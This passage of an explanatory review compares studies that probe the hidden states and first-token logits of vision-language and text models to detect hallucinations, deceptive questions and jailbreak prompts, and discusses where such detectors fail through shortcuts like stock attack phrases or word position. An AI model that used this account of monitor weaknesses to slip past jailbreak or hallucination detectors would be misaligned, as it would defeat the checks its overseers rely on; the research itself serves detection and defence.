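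The probe's choices were more accurate than the models' usual answers on all three tasks, which covered trivia, gender bias and maths. In some groups of questions where the model showed no preference for the right answer, the gain was 30 to 40 percentage points. This is much closer to what people usually mean by hidden knowledge than a probe's ability to recognise suspicious requests.

Here too, probes generalised poorly between tasks. A probe trained on one task and tested on another rarely did better than a simple confidence measure taken from the output logits. The exceptions were mostly pairs of tasks that needed similar skills, such as recalling facts.

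Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, give hidden knowledge a formal definition. Take a question q, a set of candidate answers, and a function S that scores them. The model's knowledge according to S is the share of pairs, each made of one correct and one incorrect answer, in which the correct answer gets the higher score:

K(S) = (pairs with S(q, correct) > S(q, incorrect)) / (all pairs)

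An external function may use only the model's token probabilities, while an internal function may also use its hidden states. A model has hidden knowledge if some internal function has a higher average K than every external one, by a margin large enough to rule out chance.

One example in the paper is the question of which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus that shares its name with a BMW engine. Gemma 2 9B had two correct and four incorrect candidate answers, which makes eight pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. Ranking the answers by how likely the model was to write them got three pairs right, so K, the fraction of pairs ranked correctly, was 3/8. Ranking them by the probability the model gave to "True" when asked whether each answer was true got five pairs right. A linear probe on the hidden state got all eight right.

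Gekhman and colleagues ran this comparison on about 1,700 factual questions with three models. The probe beat the best external method for every model and every type of question, by 40% on average. The gap ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. In 7.2% of cases, the model never produced a correct answer in 1,000 attempts, but the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one.

The definition requires the probe to beat *every* external function, but the experiment tried only three. None of the three was trained, while the probe learned from labelled examples. Some of the 40% gap could therefore come from the training, as could some of the gap between LLaVA's replies and its probe.

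Gekhman's definition also conflicts with the phrase "hidden knowledge" in Zhao and colleagues' study. It counts token probabilities as external, and log-probabilities differ from logits only by a constant. A signal in the first-token logits is therefore not hidden in Gekhman's sense, although someone who reads only the reply can't see it.

### Concealed, or just below the threshold?

In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) measured how much of a supposedly hidden signal is already in a model's output scores. They asked Qwen3-0.6B, a small text model, whether conclusions followed from a set of premises. It answered "YES" all 1,200 times, though half of the conclusions were false. A probe on its hidden states separated true from false with an AUC of 0.964. But the gap between the "YES" and "NO" logits already had an AUC of 0.887 without any training,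 and moving one threshold raised the model's accuracy from 50% to 81%. For the 8-billion-parameter version, the probe's AUC was only 0.008 higher than the logit gap's.

Villuri and colleagues call a verdict miscalibrated if the answer scores rank the cases well but the threshold is in the wrong place. If the answer scores are near chance but a probe does well, the verdict is concealed. If both do badly, there is no sign of a verdict.

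LLaVA's score for "No" already ranked the deceptive questions well, so its results on them look like miscalibration. Only a probe could pick out the jailbreaks. That is consistent with concealment, but a probe that had merely learned the attackers' stock phrases would produce the same pattern, and a probe on CLIP's text embeddings did almost as well.

Villuri and colleagues took more care to rule this out. Some of their false conclusions used the same words as the true ones in a different order, and the probe still scored about 0.90 on them. They also removed the premises, the textual equivalent of hiding the photo. This lowered the AUC from 0.915 to 0.592 for conclusions in which two things had swapped roles, so the probe had depended on the premises there.

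Villuri's test also raises a concern about studies like Orgad's. When models wrote their own conclusions, a classifier using ten visible features of the answer, such as its length and format, matched or beat the hidden-state probes. Such clues remain even when a study compares answers to a single question, which removes only the clues in the question. It is hard to say how much this matters for Orgad's results, because the models in Villuri's test often failed by writing fragments, which are unusually easy to spot.

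### Does the information affect the reply?

To find out whether a model uses information it has, researchers need to intervene in the model. Slobodkin and colleagues erased part of the signal for unanswerable questions in a text model and measured how much worse the model performed. Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, tried the opposite with vision-language models, strengthening their connection to information they already had.

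Researchers asked LLaVA-1.6 and Qwen2.5-VL about the colour, material or shape of objects in photos. They then used a probe to look for the correct answer in the vectors at the image positions. These positions come before the question, so they can't receive information from it. The researchers estimated that the models had encoded the visual evidence they needed in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's.

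Veikherman and colleagues then increased the attention from the text positions to the part of the image containing the object. This corrected 25.2% of the errors where the probe had detected the evidence, compared with 12% of the others. The difference suggests that the probe had often detected information the model could use. Still, about three quarters of the errors in the first group remained, and the researchers had to supply the object's location for this intervention.

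Zhao and colleagues replaced the openings of LLaVA's replies, but this does not test whether LLaVA itself uses the signal. Separate software inserts the new openings, so the replies would change either way.

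## Is the first token the best place to look, and do newer models show the same signal?

Zhao and colleagues also trained probes on the logits for later tokens in LLaVA's replies. Performance fell gradually after the first token but recovered at the end, where the logits for the special token that ends the reply did about as well as the first-token logits. The researchers did not pursue this, because by then the model has already written any harmful text.

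"The First to Know" suggests that the model has the most information when it starts to reply, but "fools itself" as it writes. Once LLaVA has written "The three cats are", that text implies that there are three cats, and the model may become more confident in the answer it has begun.

A rival explanation is that later logits mostly encode the next word. After "The three cats are", the differences between the scores for verbs like "sleeping" and "playing" could hide any sign that the question made no sense. The model may not have lost any information, since the photo and the question are still in its input. Later logits are also harder for the probe to classify. Second-token logits follow many different first words, while all first-token logits come from the same point in the conversation.

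The study's results on hidden states support this second explanation. Zhao and colleagues probed each layer of LLaVA-7B at the position of the first generated token, where the final vector produces the *second*-token logits. The earliest layers showed no signal. After about ten layers, the probes did at least as well as those on the first-token logits, except in the last few layers, where they did slightly worse. So LLaVA still had the information after generating one token, but it was harder to find in the layers closest to the output. The study has no layer-by-layer results for later tokens, so some information could still disappear further into a reply.

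The first token was the best of the early tokens. But even in the original study, the middle layers at the last token of the prompt did better than the first-token logits, so the final layer was not the best layer.

In *The Hidden Life of Tokens*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2025) found some evidence that visual information fades during a reply. Words that matched the picture slipped down the models' rankings as the reply went on. However, these words often kept fairly high ranks even when the model produced something else, and they ranked highest in layers before the last one. A method that strengthened the visual information and drew on those earlier layers cut hallucinations by about 40% on average in open-ended tasks, which suggests that much of the information was still available.

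The fading may also be uneven. *Steer Where It Matters* (2026) found that the image has little influence on the logits at most steps and a large influence at a few, which an average over a whole reply can hide.

### Ten tokens instead of one

Zollicoffer, Vu and Bhattarai (2025), in *Diverging Towards Hallucination*, directly challenged the focus on the first token. They argued that some mistakes only emerge after several words, and built a detector called MTRE that uses up to ten tokens. For each token, a classifier takes the logits and estimates p, the probability that the reply is reliable. MTRE then adds up the evidence as a log-likelihood ratio:

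Λ = Σₖ log(pₖ / (1 − pₖ))

A probability above 50% adds to the total and one below 50% subtracts from it. If the total is zero or more, MTRE classifies the reply as reliable.

Suppose the classifier gives probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.4 for the first three tokens. The corresponding log-odds are +0.41, −0.85 and −0.41. The reply would pass on the first token alone, but the three values add up to −0.85, which corresponds to a 30% chance that the reply is reliable.

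The sum treats the tokens as independent evidence, which the researchers assumed to keep the method tractable. Ten tokens at 60% each would combine to give 98%, even if all ten reflected the same clue in the question.

Zollicoffer and colleagues tested four of the older models from the "First to Know" study, including LLaVA-7B. The table gives AUC averaged over the four:

| Test | What the detector predicts | First-token probe | MTRE |
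|---|---|---|---|
| *MM-SafetyBench* | Whether the request is harmful | 96.44 | 96.16 |
| Rebuilt MAD-Bench | Whether the question is deceptive | 96.08 | 95.17 |
| MathVista | Whether the answer is right | 71.43 | 71.31 |
| Intersecting lines | Whether the count is right | 88.80 | 89.55 |
| Overlapping circles | Whether the count is right | 87.06 | 92.44 |
| Overlapping triangles | Whether the count is right | 84.53 | 91.33 |
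| Nested squares | Whether the count is right | 52.67 | 91.59 |

The first two rows replicate the original result. The new team's first-token probe for LLaVA-7B scored 97.31 on jailbreaks and 97.16 on deceptive questions, almost exactly what Zhao and colleagues had reported. But the datasets were built in the same way, so they probably contain the same clues.

MTRE did best on counting, perhaps partly because the answer came later in the reply. For circles and triangles, LLaVA was prompted to count out loud ("One, Two, Three"), so the first word would usually be the same whatever the total, while the first ten tokens could include the answer itself. Every circle image contained three or four circles, so a detector could learn that a reply counting to five was wrong without detecting any uncertainty in the model.

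MTRE also helped when the models judged their own answers and the detector had to predict whether that judgement was right. On MathVista, the average AUC in this test rose from 73.6 to 79.0. In self-evaluation, the logits of reliable and unreliable replies differed most at later tokens.

The abstract reports an average gain of 9.4 points over the first-token probe, but the paper does not explain how the team calculated it. Most gains in its tables are smaller, and several are negative. The largest by far, about 39 points, is on nested squares, where the first-token probe scored close to chance.

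The comparison also changes both the number of tokens and the type of classifier. The first-token probe is linear, while MTRE's classifier is a neural network with self-attention. The settings listed for the counting tests imply that this network's input layer alone has about 16 million weights. Zollicoffer and colleagues don't report testing the network on only the first token, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the extra tokens.

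### The position shortcut

Using more tokens can also introduce a new shortcut, which is position in the text. *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied seven detectors that flag invented objects in image captions. Its baseline scored each object only by how late it appeared in the caption. Across six models, this baseline had an average AUC of 79.7, against 81.3 for the best detector. On LLaVA-1.5-13B, position divided by caption length beat all seven detectors.

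Models probably mention large, obvious objects before small, doubtful ones. To see whether two attention-based detectors relied on this pattern, Chen and colleagues deleted the sentences before an object, which moved the object earlier, and compared the effect with replacing those sentences with neutral text. On LLaVA-1.5-13B, position explained about 93% and 98% of the drop in the two detectors' scores. When the researchers asked the model to describe the smallest or least obvious things first, both detectors fell to near chance.

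This shortcut can't help a first-token probe, because the position is always the same, but it could help a detector that uses several tokens. MTRE classifies each reply as a whole, so the closest equivalent is the reply's length. When a reply has fewer than ten tokens, MTRE skips the missing ones, so the number of terms in its sum depends on length. Zollicoffer and colleagues did not compare MTRE with a baseline that used length alone.

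### Predicting hallucinations in newer models

In *HALP*, Kogilathota, E G and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest test on newer models. They gave eight open models, with 2 to 12 billion parameters, 10,000 image questions from six benchmarks. GPT-4 compared each reply with a reference answer and marked whether it contained a hallucination. The researchers then trained small neural networks to predict those marks from vectors the models compute before writing anything.

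One of those vectors is the final-layer state at the last token of the prompt, the same h that produces the first-token logits. HALP therefore tests the information behind those logits, although its classifiers are not linear. It also uses answer labels for every question. The table gives AUC scores for h, for the image alone (before the language model has processed it), and for the best of the five layers tested:

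| Model | Image alone | Final layer (h) | Best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 67.36 | 93.49 | 93.49 (final) |
| Molmo-7B | 68.30 | 91.93 | 93.65 (halfway) |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 78.73 | 91.50 | 92.15 (three-quarters) |
| Phi-4-VL | 61.66 | 90.33 | 93.05 (three-quarters) |
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 61.08 | 90.26 | 90.53 (three-quarters) |
| SmolVLM2-2.2B | 72.38 | 90.14 | 92.72 (three-quarters) |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 77.03 | 89.59 | 92.59 (halfway) |
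| FastVLM-7B | 68.30 | 61.36 | 67.15 (first) |

For seven of the eight models, h predicted hallucinations well, and choosing a better layer added at most three points. For the eighth, FastVLM, the image alone worked better than h. Kogilathota and colleagues suggest that FastVLM integrates images and text more weakly, but they did not test this.

A high AUC still leaves many false alarms, because only about one reply in ten contained a hallucination. At the threshold with the best F1 score, the Gemma-3 classifier caught 71% of hallucinations, but 43% of the replies it flagged contained none.

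The scores also depended heavily on the kind of question. Averaged across models, AUC was 86.3 for recognising attributes such as colour, but 69.4 for questions about knowledge and identity. For questions about time and video it was 45.6, slightly worse than guessing. This figure is unreliable because there were only 170 such questions, and about a fifth of them would have been in the test set.

All eight subject areas scored below the overall average of 87.3. This can happen because a classifier can improve its score on pooled questions by recognising the type of question. If a model gets half the questions wrong in one group and 10% wrong in another group of the same size, a classifier could give every question in the harder group the same high score and every question in the easier group the same low score. It couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones within either group, but its AUC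 on the pooled questions would still be about 74.

In HALP, the hallucination rate ranged from 6% to 47% across subject areas, so pooling them probably raised the overall score. Pooling can't explain most of the result, because the two largest areas, with 60% of the questions, each scored about 86 on their own. But those areas could themselves mix easy and hard benchmarks.

Training on five benchmarks and testing on the sixth would give a clearer answer, but Kogilathota and colleagues report no such test. They split the pooled questions at random, with 80% for training. POPE asks several questions about each photo, so the same photo could appear on both sides of the split. Some text probes did badly when the dataset changed, so HALP's scores are best read as results for the kinds of question it was trained on.

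### Why the middle layers often do better

Two further studies looked for the layers where the signal is clearest. In *HiddenDetect*, Jiang, Gao and colleagues (2025) chose twenty tokens associated with refusals or danger, such as "sorry" and "illegal". At every layer, they multiplied the hidden state at the last prompt position by W, the matrix that normally produces the logits, and measured how closely the resulting scores aligned with the chosen tokens. At the final layer, this is roughly a first-token probe with equal weights on the twenty tokens and zero on the rest.

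The difference between harmful and safe prompts grew in the middle of the network and shrank towards the end. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.6, layers 16 to 29 separated them best. On *MM-SafetyBench*, those layers alone gave an AUC of 97.7, compared with 96.0 for all layers and 75.0 for the other layers. For jailbreaks with generated images, the refusal signal peaked later than for text-only jailbreaks.

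The high scores warrant some caution because Jiang and colleagues took their safe prompts from MM-Vet, a general test of visual abilities. Zhao and colleagues had abandoned a similar comparison because ordinary questions looked too different from the attacks. HiddenDetect trains no weights, which limits how much it can learn from such differences. But the team used twelve example prompts to pick the layers, and two of the harmful ones contained a stock *MM-SafetyBench* phrase.

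Kawasaki, Tanaka and Nishida (2026), in *Responses Fall Short of Understanding*, compared probes with replies on yes-or-no questions about documents, charts and simple images. They used larger models, including the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL, and trained linear probes on up to 100,000 examples per task. Its results, in percent accuracy, were:

| Task | Reply | Best probe |
|---|---|---|
| Colours and shapes | 67.96 | 92.78 |
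| Reading words | 54.43 | 79.84 |
| Parts of a document | 66.50 | 92.89 |
| Charts | 63.34 | 70.48 |

The best layer often came before the last one. Kawasaki and colleagues suggest that the final layers prepare for the next token and lose some of the linear signal for the answer, and Kogilathota and colleagues offer a similar hypothesis. This explanation also fits what Zhao and colleagues saw at the first generated token, but none of the three studies tested the cause directly.

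The study's design partly explains the gaps between probe and reply. Kawasaki and colleagues kept only questions that a smaller Qwen2.5-VL model had answered wrongly, so they may have selected for weaknesses that the larger model shares. The probes were also trained on the tasks, while the model producing the replies was not. When the team fine-tuned all the language model's layers on the same tasks, accuracy on colours and shapes rose from 68% to 92%, and the gap shrank from 25 points to 4. For reading words, a gap of 16 points remained. Fine-tuning only selected groups of layers, including the middle ones, often narrowed the gaps further.

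### Models that reason before they answer

None of these studies applies a first-token probe to a vision-language model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, and such a test is hard to find elsewhere. In these models, the first token begins the reasoning and may come hundreds of words before the answer. The model has still processed the photo and the question by then, so a probe of the first token's logits might recognise a deceptive question just as well. Predicting whether the answer will be right could be harder, since the model can make or correct mistakes while reasoning.

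One option is to probe later, after the reasoning steps. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) describes a linear probe for models that do some of their visual reasoning in vectors instead of words. The probe uses the hidden state that produces the first token of the answer.

The closest evidence on written reasoning comes from a text-only model. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) probed a model that passes its input through the same layers several times, using hidden states from the prompt and the first 48 tokens of its reasoning. Among replies that had not yet stated an answer, the probe predicted whether the eventual answer would be correct with an AUC of 75.8, compared with 51.5 for a classifier using surface features of the text. The test included only 45 wrong answers. Across questions, predictions from the hidden states were no better than those of a fine-tuned language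 model given only the visible text, so much of the information the probe found may already have been in that text.
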